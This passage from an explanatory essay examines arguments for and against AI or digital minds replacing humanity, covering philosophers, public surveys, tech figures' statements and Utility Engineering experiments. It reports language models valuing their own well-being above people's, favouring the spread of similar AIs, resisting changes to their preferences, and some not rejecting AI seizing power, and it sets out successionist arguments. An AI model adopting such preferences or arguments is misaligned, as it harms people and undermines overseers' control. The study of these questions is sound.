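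People might only be grieving for those the asteroid would kill, so Scheffler adds a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Everyone on Earth becomes infertile, so no one else is born, but no one dies early. Scheffler thinks people would still despair, which would mean that they depend on strangers who do not yet exist. He also thinks that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, so people who value singing, friendship and jokes have reason to want somebody to carry them on.

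Scheffler's claim is a conjecture about psychology, and people might adapt better than he expects. Many childless people in their eighties enjoy their lives, but other people are still having children, and nobody has experienced a world where that is impossible.

James Lenman's *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) weakens this argument. Humanity will die out sooner or later, so some generation will have to be the last. Delay changes which people suffer the harms of being last, but does not prevent those harms. Lenman also doubts that it is better, from an impersonal point of view, for humanity to last longer, just as extra chapters do not improve a good novel. He accepts that each generation has its own reasons to want extinction not to come soon. He and Scheffler therefore agree about a good deal, since both base the case for delaying extinction on what living people care about.

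A defender of the total view would answer that delaying extinction also adds happy generations. If humanity lasted a thousand generations instead of ten, one generation would still be the last, but 990 more would have enjoyed their lives. Lenman does not think that creating more happy people makes the world better, so the argument depends on the same disputed question as the argument about replaceability.

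Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable as an end and not only as a means. This gives a reason to preserve humanity that depends neither on the sum of happiness nor on the feelings of the living. We should usually respond to something with final value by preserving it, not by making as much of it as possible. Someone who loves a language wants people to go on speaking it, but need not want as many speakers as possible. Frick can therefore regret extinction without concluding that people must have as many babies as they can. He can also answer Lenman, because wanting a valuable thing to continue does not require believing that each extra century increases total value.

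Frick has to say what about humanity has this value, and he mentions things like complex language, moral sensitivity, art, science and a sense of history, none of which requires a biological body. If digital minds had all of these, Frick's argument might give people a reason to make sure that some beings with them continued to exist, but not much reason to insist that those beings be human. He could reply that humanity itself has value, not just its abilities, but then he needs something like Cohen's attachment to particular things.

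Whether digital heirs would satisfy Scheffler depends on what they did. Suppose the last babies have been born, but digital minds will take over the laboratories, libraries and concert halls. A mathematician might be content, since somebody will go on using the theorems. A cancer researcher would get little comfort from heirs who cannot have cancer. A person who teaches a village's traditional dances would want heirs who danced them and enjoyed it, not just a machine that stored recordings. Uploads could most easily do this, since they would start out with human tastes. Very capable heirs might also discourage people by outdoing them. A composer who knew that machines would soon write far better music might see less point in composing, even though there would still be an audience in the future.

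Scheffler's argument counts against even voluntary extinction if the last generations would find their lives empty. It would no longer apply if they came to see the machines as their heirs.

### Loyalty to one's own species

Many people would object to replacement simply because they are human and prefer humans. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this attitude in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published after his death in 2003. He thought that nothing, including humans, was important to the universe. Humans are important to one another, and he saw no need to claim more than that. When people hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send help without asking how rational or self-aware the victims are.

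Critics call this preference for humans speciesism and compare it to racism, which also favours "one of us" without a good reason. Williams replied that racists have seldom treated skin colour as a sufficient reason. When challenged, they invented false, self-serving claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such claims. Savulescu objects that this difference is a historical accident, since racists could have appealed to skin colour alone. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work in practice, and that Williams admitted the difference does not prove that favouring humans is innocent. Savulescu seems right that the difference proves very little, because racism would be no better without the false claims.

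Williams's stronger argument was that Singer's alternative to a preference for humans also relies on traits that humans happen to have and admire. Singer bases the right to life on traits such as self-awareness and rationality, but Williams argued that, apart from what humans care about, self-awareness matters no more than the remarkable abilities of insects. Savulescu replies that some things, such as pain, are bad whether or not anyone cares about them. Philosophers have not settled whether there are reasons that don't depend on what anyone cares about, but Grau notes that if there are, one of them could be a reason to care about humanity.

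Williams also distrusted the impartial point of view from which a person might judge humanity's replacement an improvement. He argued that an observer who really felt all the suffering on Earth would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu objected that the observer would feel all the happiness too. Grau doubts that this would be much comfort, and compares the case to Dostoevsky's question of whether one would build a happy world on the torture of one child. But a person can judge fairly between strangers without feeling what they feel, as a good judge does, so Williams's argument does not show that impartial judgement is impossible.

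Another of Williams's contrasts with racism may not hold for digital minds, which could argue their own case. He thought that because animals, unlike oppressed people, cannot speak for themselves, the only question about them was how humans should treat them. Williams did imagine something similar to digital minds: aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than people at running peaceful societies. They might want to painlessly remove some of humanity's prejudices and customs, or even conclude, as Dietrich did, that things will never improve until humanity is gone. Williams thought that anyone who rejected all loyalty to the species might have to agree with them, and that the only remaining question would be "Which side are you on?"

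Grau quotes Singer as saying, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would decide that humanity should come to an end, but he would accept the decision. Savulescu says that people might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line", though he would let individuals resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this exception gives people the answer they want only by setting morality aside.

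Resisting the aliens doesn't require loyalty, however. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander (2024) asks whether it was racist for Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. It plainly was not, because the rights to life, liberty and property would hold whichever side was more advanced. Killing is therefore a poor test of partiality, and a choice about whom to create is a better one because nobody's rights are at stake.

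In the post *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), Nina Panickssery argues against AI successionism, the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She objects because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilize her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them.

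She accepts very gradual change if each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next, as when chimpanzee-like ancestors evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. She might also accept uploads if they were faithful copies of people and lived full lives. She therefore objects mainly to designed AI.

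Panickssery says that biology has hardwired her preference. One reader replied that biology has also given people an urge to hurt their opponents, which they should resist. An instinct therefore needs some further endorsement, but most people do endorse loving their families on reflection, and few endorse cruelty. Another reader asked what makes someone one's "kind", since a grandchild might adopt a child who is genetically very distant. This reader thought that anyone happy to be replaced by their grandchildren is already a successionist of a sort. That goes too far, because grandchildren usually join a family while their grandparents are still alive, and this doesn't require sterilizing anyone.

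McMahan, who was Williams's doctoral student, raises two more serious problems in his memoir *Bernard Williams*. First, parents have a stronger reason to help their own child than to help a stranger, but being a parent does not weaken their reason not to kill the stranger. Second, shared species membership is a much weaker tie than that between parent and child. McMahan places it among the weakest ties, beside membership of the same race. If he is right, people may prefer to have human children, but may not destroy conscious digital minds to make room for them. The preference might also be too weak to outweigh a large gain in well-being.

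Loyalty to humans might not exclude digital minds. Savulescu expects that few people would care if half the population turned out to be made of silicon, and he takes this to show that species is morally irrelevant. Grau thinks it shows only that people don't use the word "human" the way biologists do. On Grau's reading, loyalty to humans might one day extend to digital minds that had grown up among people and shared their lives, but not to a machine that had merely outcompeted them.

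Some of Panickssery's readers hoped to avoid the conflict by dividing up space. One proposed giving people with ordinary values everything within a billion light years and giving the rest to those who wanted to maximize value. Another pointed out that dividing space would not settle every disagreement. Someone who wants to protect the Earth's ecosystems and someone who wants to end the suffering of the animals in them cannot both get what they want.

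### Successors that feel nothing

The arguments for replacement assume that somebody would enjoy the future. Alexander thinks it would be a loss, perhaps a total one, if consciousness vanished from the universe. If consciousness comes with any sufficiently clever information processing, machines able to outcompete people would have it too, and it would not be lost. But consciousness might depend on something special about brains. Alexander mentions brain waves, which seem closely linked to human consciousness and which AI systems lack. He also worries that a machine selected for a single goal might have no use for music, which may be a by-product of how human brains work.

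Consciousness could disappear without anyone noticing. Machines trained on human writing could describe joy and grief convincingly without feeling either, and after the last human died, no one would be left to question whether the machines felt anything.

In the earlier example, the ten children would have their 500 good years in any case, but the ten digital minds would have their 600 only if they were conscious, so the comparison depends heavily on how likely that is. The third column adds a one-in-ten risk that conscious digital minds would be miserable, with each bad year cancelling a good one.

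| Chance that the minds are conscious | Ten digital minds | Ten digital minds, with a risk of misery | A thousand digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 5 | 600 |
| 50% | 300 | 240 | 30,000 |
| 90% | 540 | 432 | 54,000 |
| 100% | 600 | 480 | 60,000 |

With equal numbers and no risk of misery, replacement is better than having children only if the chance of consciousness is above 83%. With the risk of misery, it is worse even if consciousness is certain. But a thousand digital minds have a higher expected value than the ten children even if the chance of consciousness is just 1%. Choosing them means accepting a 99% chance that there will be no experience at all, which many people would see as a reason to distrust expected values here. The minds would probably all be built alike, so making more of them would not reduce the risk that none is conscious.

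Waiting might be better than either choice. Suppose digital minds have a 90% chance of being conscious, there is no risk that they would be miserable, and replacement cannot be undone. Replacing humans at once then has an expected value of 5,400 good years over ten generations. If people instead had children for one more generation and science then settled whether digital minds are conscious, they could choose digital minds only if those minds were conscious. The expected value would be 500 + 9 × 590, or 5,810 good years. This advantage disappears if science never settles the question, and advocates of replacement would then have to decide how much doubt they could accept.

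This objection applies to designed AI however it takes over, even with everyone's consent. It also applies to uploads if a copied brain might not be conscious, but hardly at all to modified humans who keep living brains. If unconscious machines replaced humans but left wild animals alone, consciousness would survive on Earth, for better or worse. If they also destroyed the animals' habitats, they would remove the last creatures that could feel anything, and the machines would have no happiness of their own to justify the loss.

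### Consent and the way extinction happens

Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, as one might distinguish dying from being dead. As an equivalence theorist, Torres opposes extinction only because of what going extinct would do to people.

Derek Parfit thought that the loss of all future human life would matter far more than the deaths involved in extinction. He compared peace with a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends all future human life. The astronomer Carl Sagan put the number of possible future people at 500 trillion, assuming that humanity survived for ten million years at a steady population. The roughly eight billion people alive today are less than 0.002% of that number.

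Successors make this way of thinking dangerous. If happy machines supplied the 500 trillion lives instead, someone who counted only the total would have little reason to object, even if the machines had begun by killing everybody. On Torres's view, the machines' later happiness would not make the killing any less bad. But that view gives no reason to object to a replacement that everybody freely accepted.

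A peaceful extinction might still be worse to live through than it sounds. Torres suggests that people who knew they were the last would suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not, because they could not console each other by saying that it was not the end of the world. Even Benatar allows that a few more births might be justified to make the end less miserable. Machines could run hospitals and grow food for an ageing population, but the youngest people would still have to live with a decision others made before they were born.

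It is also unclear what would count as consent. Alexander would be most willing to accept a successor that did not want to replace people by force, but people's wishes can be overridden without force. A couple who decide not to have children cannot make that decision for their neighbours, and a majority vote would not make the minority's childlessness voluntary. In the gradual scenarios that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might lose their land through legal sales without anyone having agreed to the result.

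Panickssery's condition that each generation should endorse the next seems to offer more protection, but it would still permit large changes made in small steps. One of her readers remembered fighting changes in himself that he later approved of, and expected more changes that would horrify him now. Similarly, each generation might approve of its slightly altered children, and the tenth might be quite happy with itself, although the first would have been appalled by it. Giving the first generation a veto over the tenth would prevent this, but a similar veto would have let medieval villagers forbid the modern world.

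## Surveys of people and tests of AI models

Humanity could freely accept replacement only if most people were willing to be replaced. Psychologists have asked people how bad human extinction would be, and others have asked AI researchers how likely it is. The answers are an imperfect guide to how people would feel about happy machines taking over.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Derek Parfit's prediction that most people would disagree with him about extinction. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these from best to worst in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who counts only deaths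 should choose the first difference, because it involves four times as many deaths. Choosing the second implies that extinction is uniquely bad.

Some participants read a different version, in which the catastrophe struck zebras, or made people sterile instead of killing them. Others read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, or a promise that this future would be "better than today in every conceivable way". The table gives the percentage who judged extinction uniquely bad.

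| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras die | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit's prediction was right about the public, at least when the questions did not mention the future. Schubert and colleagues think people feel so strongly for the human victims that they overlook what comes later. The zebra result fits this explanation, since people apparently find it easier to think of zebras than of humans as a species. The sterility result is weaker evidence, because the American increase from 19% to 29% was not statistically significant.

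The last row shows that people care how good the future is, which might encourage supporters of replacement. But participants read about a wonderful future for humans, and they also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Machine successors might preserve both. To find out whether such successors would satisfy people, researchers would need to test a version in which humanity dies out and happy digital minds follow.

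The total view also implies that adding a happy person makes the world better. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether it does, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not better") to 7 ("definitely better"), close to the midpoint. So the public does not clearly share the assumption that makes a huge population of happy machines look like an improvement.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample whether it would be good or bad if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. The samples were small, with 143 to 251 people each. In each sample, 66 to 70% said it would be bad, 21 to 27% said neither, and 7 to 9% said good. The few who said good may have been thinking of wildlife or human cruelty, so their answers do not show support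 for replacing humans with machines.

Most participants imagined a catastrophe with great suffering, but on average they thought extinction would be bad even without the suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Successors could carry on human science, and a peaceful transition would avoid most of the pain, but neither would satisfy someone who thinks the duty is to future humans.

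### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked AI researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In its third survey, half of those who answered said 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that such wording influences the answers. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four different wordings gave similar results in 2023, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the fourth.

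Even if the wording is fair, the answers do not give the probability of replacement. An AI that killed everyone and then broke down would leave no successor, and people who lived comfortably under machine rule might count as disempowered without being extinct. The answers also do not measure approval, since a researcher who dreads the outcome and one who hopes for it could both say 5%.

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% of researchers in another survey were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. Misuse, misinformation and jobs were each the main worry of more researchers. This is compatible with a median risk estimate of 5%, because a person can take a small chance of extinction seriously and still worry more about something already happening.

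In a panel of experts consulted by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre, 56% said that once AI is much more advanced, it would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. This question is closer to replacement, but the three verbs describe very different futures. A satnav, for example, already guides many people's journeys without replacing them.

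### The claim that 5 to 10% of AI developers accept replacement

People sometimes say that 5 to 10% of AI developers would find it acceptable for AI to supplant humanity. The figure appears in a reader's comment under Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?*, not in the essay itself. The reader cites no survey, so the figure is best treated as somebody's impression.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a similar number, though it is a forecast about humanity rather than a count of developers. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) expects 1 to 10% of all humans to tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving people. In Critch's account, this change gives that minority more and more power until AI systems replace them too. In the comments on the post, Critch puts the chance of extinction by this route at 50%, and adds a 35% chance that people die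 out after losing control of an early advanced AI. The total of 85% by 2050 is far above the AI Impacts median. One reader doubted that a lack of opposition would be the main problem, arguing that the people who hold most economic and political power would strongly oppose extinction if they saw it coming.

The evidence that some developers hold such views is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of what percentage do. The writer Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at leading AI companies off the record. According to Qureshi's summary of a podcast with Sun, a minority were indifferent to a future run by AI or preferred it, a view Sun calls "successionist-lite". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an AI company researcher who was cheerful about human extinction because the machines had learned from human writing. But the reporter met this researcher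 at a symposium for people interested in worthy successors, so the encounter is poor evidence of how common the view is.

A proper survey would have to define replacement. A developer might accept people choosing to have fewer children over many centuries, but be horrified by machines killing people. The answers might also change quickly. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that the dangers of AI are painful to think about, so people will be drawn to ideologies that make replacement seem heroic or inevitable. If Kulveit is right, support could grow simply because people became more frightened.

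### How soon experts expect digital minds

Whether replacement would preserve anything of value depends partly on whether machines can be conscious. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 researchers and forecasters about this for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and considered only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

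The median expert gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that somebody will eventually create one. The median estimate of the chance that one would exist was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. If the first arrived by 2040 and came from machine learning, the median expert expected that within five years of its arrival, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. The experts disagreed about whether these minds would be happy. Some thought designers would build them for well-being, while others expected neglect, mistreatment or suffering during training.

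Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. They also cite a larger survey in which both AI researchers and the American public gave conscious AI an even chance of existing by 2050. Their agreement gives the date a little support, although both groups could be wrong.

These forecasts make an early replacement look risky. In the earlier comparison between ten children and ten digital minds, the digital minds were the better choice only if their chance of being conscious was above 83%. The experts' 90% is the chance that conscious machines are possible, so it does not show that a particular machine would meet that threshold. Also, 89% of the experts thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Machines might therefore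 be able to run the world before any of them are conscious.

### Protectors and successors in the debate about AI risk

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) report in *Why They Disagree* that people who argue about extinction from AI mostly disagree about what will happen. They used several AI models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme, said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each argument into claims about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, then compared optimists with pessimists. In the debate about existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26% were about forecasts and only 11% were about values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

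The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects personal AI assistants to protect people from manipulative AI, much as spam filters block junk mail. That is a much smaller job than protecting the living world, which is what Lovelock had in mind. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligence that keeps modifying itself. Other pessimists on the podcast go further and expect such a system to pursue goals that leave no place for humans.

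LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, which successionists dispute. An argument with a successionist might look more like the podcast's debate about AI companions, where the two sides disagreed over what makes a relationship genuine. A third of the disagreements in that debate were about values. Koçak and colleagues suggest that research can narrow disputes about causes, but disputes about values need negotiation. Better forecasts would therefore do little to change the mind of someone who welcomes replacement.

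### How models weigh people against AI

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer. Each state was given as a short description, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The team asked each question with the options in both orders, to reduce the effect of biases such as favouring "A".

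They then looked for a set of numbers that would reproduce each model's choices. Every outcome x gets an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If they are one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, it chooses the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time. Averages and variances of this kind fitted the larger models' choices best. The largest models also hardly ever made circular choices, such as x over y, y over z and z over x.

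To compare lives or well-being, the team fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good X:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Each good has its own values of a and b. Amounts of two goods are worth the same to the model when their curves give the same utility, and this sets an exchange rate between the goods. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, one Japanese life had the same utility as about ten American lives. GPT-4o also ranked its own well-being, measured in years of healthy life, above that of a middle-class American. It ranked the well-being of other AI systems above that of some people.

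These results are disturbing, but the method can make a slight preference look like a strong one. Suppose a is 0.1 for both American and Japanese lives, so the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices, and b is 0.23 higher for Japanese lives. With each variance at 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59% of the time. The method would still report an exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life, because 0.1 × ln 10 is 0.23.

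Forcing a choice also hides indifference. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked directly, but they think the pattern of its choices shows that it does. The model may instead have no settled view and pick a letter based on associations from its training text. The exchange rates alone cannot show which explanation is right.

More encouragingly, larger models tended to reject outcomes in which an AI gains power by physical force, although a few capable models did not. But models also moderately favoured outcomes in which AI systems similar to themselves spread. That comes closer to a preference for succession than the value GPT-4o placed on its own well-being, because an AI could value its own welfare highly without wanting to replace anyone.

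### How a test could include nature

Mazeika and colleagues name animal species among the goods their method can compare, and suggest the goat as a possible unit of exchange, but the results they discuss in detail concern people and AI systems. Placing a high value on goats would not make a model a good steward of the Earth. Goats have stripped the vegetation from many islands, and such a model might let them eat a rare plant to extinction.

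To test the ecological forecast, researchers would need to pose choices in which measures of harm conflict. They could ask a model whether to build a data centre on a wetland or accept less computing power, and whether to cull rats to save a rare bird. They could then give the model control of a simulated budget to see whether it acted on its answers, since a model might praise wetlands but drain them if that helped it finish a task.

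### From stated preferences to conduct

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether models' preferences carried over to questions without fixed options, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. On more than 60% of these questions, the largest models gave the answer they assigned the highest utility. This doesn't show whether the models would act on their answers.

People's stated beliefs can also be a poor guide to their priorities. In one of Coleman and colleagues' experiments, participants said how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among those who had first considered everyone in a city of a million people dying. Yet the two groups gave extinction about the same priority when they compared it with healthcare, education and other causes. A change in belief that doesn't affect a person's next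 few answers may not affect how they vote or what they build.

What distant successors would value depends partly on whether the values of early systems last. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed. If successors shared this aversion and could act on it, the values of early systems might persist for a very long time, so flaws in present models would matter a great deal. But developers can still change those values. The team also retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations outside its training.

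The simulated citizens were based on American census data, and an assembly from another country might have taught the model something different. Companies have also replaced GPT-4o with newer models, so its exchange rates may not hold for AI in 2026. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as the models grew, probably because their training data overlapped. This is some reason to expect similar leanings in later models, though competition or gradual drift, as Hendrycks, Landry and Ellen describe, could change them over many generations.

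Surveys of people might be a better guide to the values of uploads, but not if most uploads are copies of a few unusually productive people, as Hanson expects.

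## Public statements and policy on replacing humanity

Several well-known people in the AI industry have publicly discussed AI replacing humanity, but nobody has reliably counted how many AI developers would accept it. Reports of their remarks often fail to distinguish between people who predict that machines will take over and dread it, those who accept the prospect without much regret, and those who want it to happen.

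### Technologists who predict, accept or want replacement

In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Elon Musk wrote that he hoped humans were not just a biological bootloader. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, loads the main software and then has nothing more to do. The next year Musk fell out with Google co-founder Larry Page over the same subject. According to Vox, Page thought people should let digital minds take over, and accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing. This account comes from Musk and others who heard the argument, not from Page, so it is weak evidence of exactly what Page believes.

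On 5 October 2026 Musk used the metaphor again, more cheerfully, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) collects reactions to the post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also thought Musk was welcoming a successor species.

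Musk's description of humanity as a biological bootloader for machine intelligence implies that humans will have served their purpose, but not that anyone should remove them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes him as still worried about AI safety. In July he had told The Economist that humans would lose meaningful control in about ten years. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reports that he put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20%, but thought it was arguably better to keep building the technology because nobody could realistically stop it. He seems to be coming to accept the loss of control he predicts, but a one-line post is weak evidence that he wants humans gone.

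Sam Altman used the bootloader metaphor too, in a 2017 essay quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. He wrote that people could be the bootloader and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", or they could work out how to merge with machines, which he preferred. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and he signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for uploading. So he wanted people to become one kind of successor to avoid losing out to another. Whether that would save anyone depends on whether a person survives uploading. Altman has since written that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them".

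Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher at the University of Alberta, said he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA" when David Price asked him whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts Price's Wall Street Journal essay about the exchange. Sutton compares AI systems to children, and asks whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. They would not, but they would want somebody to intervene if their grown-up child was trying to kill the neighbours.

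Sutton's answer shows acceptance, but perhaps not desire. The headline of Landymore's article, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, omits this distinction, although the text describes such people only as "pretty okay with" the prospect.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) comes closest to wanting humanity replaced. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, founded the movement in 2022 to speed up the development of advanced AI, and has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". His founding notes, which Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, draw on a theory about how matter can rearrange itself to absorb more energy from its surroundings. Verdon infers that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, and that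 people should help bring those futures about.

The inference is poor, because a physical tendency isn't in itself a reason to promote its outcome. Gravity tends to bring buildings down, but that doesn't mean architects should help. Verdon's goal would also be alarming for wildlife, because capturing and degrading as much useful energy as possible produces waste heat. If successors pursued that goal on the Earth's surface, they would reach Balbi and Lingam's temperature thresholds sooner.

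Some of e/acc's admirers may not share its views on humanity. Vox notes that the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints" in a manifesto. But in the same manifesto, he says people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology".

The people who made these statements appeal to inevitability, the value of intelligence or the fear of being left behind, but not to ecology. The hope that machines would be better for the Earth comes from Lovelock, Dietrich and Istvan, none of whom runs an AI company.

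### The Worthy Successor symposium

In September 2025, Faggella held a symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel, who had agreed to name only the keynote speakers, attended and described it for Vox in May 2026. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy.

One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. In his own talk, Faggella described consciousness as perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe and compared it to a flame that humanity carries. He thought people should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much farther and have experiences better than any that humans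 can imagine.

The guests disagreed about what should succeed humanity. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed that AI should work out how to merge with people and then direct the evolution of both. He expected only a select group of humans to make the transition. The AI company researcher who was cheerful about human extinction saw no need for a merger. Others hoped some version of humanity would continue through longer lives, enhancement and eventually uploading.

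Faggella's metaphor fails if machines are not conscious, because passing them the torch would put the flame out. It also leaves out other animals that are probably conscious, such as elephants and crows. Anyone who considers consciousness so rare and precious has a reason to protect those animals now. Nobody in Samuel's account argued on behalf of other species.

Samuel considers successionism influential, not fringe. The guest list partly supports this, but guests can attend out of curiosity, as reporters do, and their attendance does not show what their employers' policies are. Faggella's remark to Carson also suggests he knows that few people outside the room agree with him.

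### Torres on the word "successionism"

Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term "AI successionism" hides a more widespread wish to replace humanity. Torres writes that the term covers people who want newly designed AI to take over, but that many who reject this idea still want "posthumans" to take over, as long as they are transformed versions of people, such as uploaded minds. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist and sees their disagreement as being over which kind of extinction is best.

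The examples include Altman, Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei has written that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", though he also mentions risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that *Homo sapiens* should die out.

Torres is right that the term is narrow, but wanting posthumans to exist is different from wanting them to replace everyone else. Torres calls the first wish the coexistence view, and thinks coexistence could not last because ordinary people would be useless to posthumans and would use resources that posthumans wanted. People who hold the coexistence view and doubt this forecast are not hoping for extinction. The forecast may also be wrong. Rich countries support millions of retired people, partly because they vote, own property and have families who love them. Ordinary humans would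 be safer if they kept similar protections, though Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to fear that they would lose them.

On 25 November 2026, Amodei answered a related charge in a post replying to Axios. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints the post in full. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but did not discuss uploads or enhancement. His objection would still allow voters in a healthy democracy to choose to become posthuman.

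In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) objects to Kirsch's pairing of transhumanists with antihumanists and calls the symmetry between them false.

### Why the idea might spread

Kulveit asks why people might adopt successionism, leaving aside whether it is true. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could end in disaster. They also want to be good people, to be on the winning side of history, and to believe that progress makes life better. A story in which replacing humanity is heroic or inevitable eases the tension between their work and these wishes. Kulveit expects such stories to appeal most to people who work closest to AI, and to become more attractive as very capable AI gets nearer.

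The stories draw on older ideas, including Moravec's description of future machines as "mind children" and the campaign against racism, which serves as a model for treating loyalty to humans as bigotry. Kulveit adds that some environmentalists feel collective guilt about what people have done to nature and animals, and that others could twist this guilt into a claim that it would be fair for a morally superior successor to replace humanity. Dietrich's essay makes roughly this argument, but Kulveit quotes no technologist who does.

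Chatbots might spread these ideas too. Companies train their models to appear harmless and content to serve, but a chatbot character that claims to be conscious and wins sympathy online may persuade people to keep it going. Kulveit expects chatbots to promote mainly milder ideas, such as partnership between humans and AI.

Explaining why a belief is appealing does not show that it is false. One reader complained that psychologizing opponents before answering their arguments is bad form, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about beliefs in AI doom, and accepted that the essay could have used several examples instead of one.

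If support for replacement turns out to be highest near AI laboratories, it might be because people who work there are relieving their guilt, or because they know more than outsiders about what machines can do. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people for their views before and after they join a laboratory.

Kulveit argues directly against successionism in an appendix. He says people sometimes defend the modest claim that some future succession might be good, then act as if they had shown that the kind likely to happen by default would be good. He thinks humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before making a decision they may be unable to reverse. He also expects that replacement would in practice require force or trickery, since most people want their children to inherit the future.

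### The November 2026 dispute over handing power to AI

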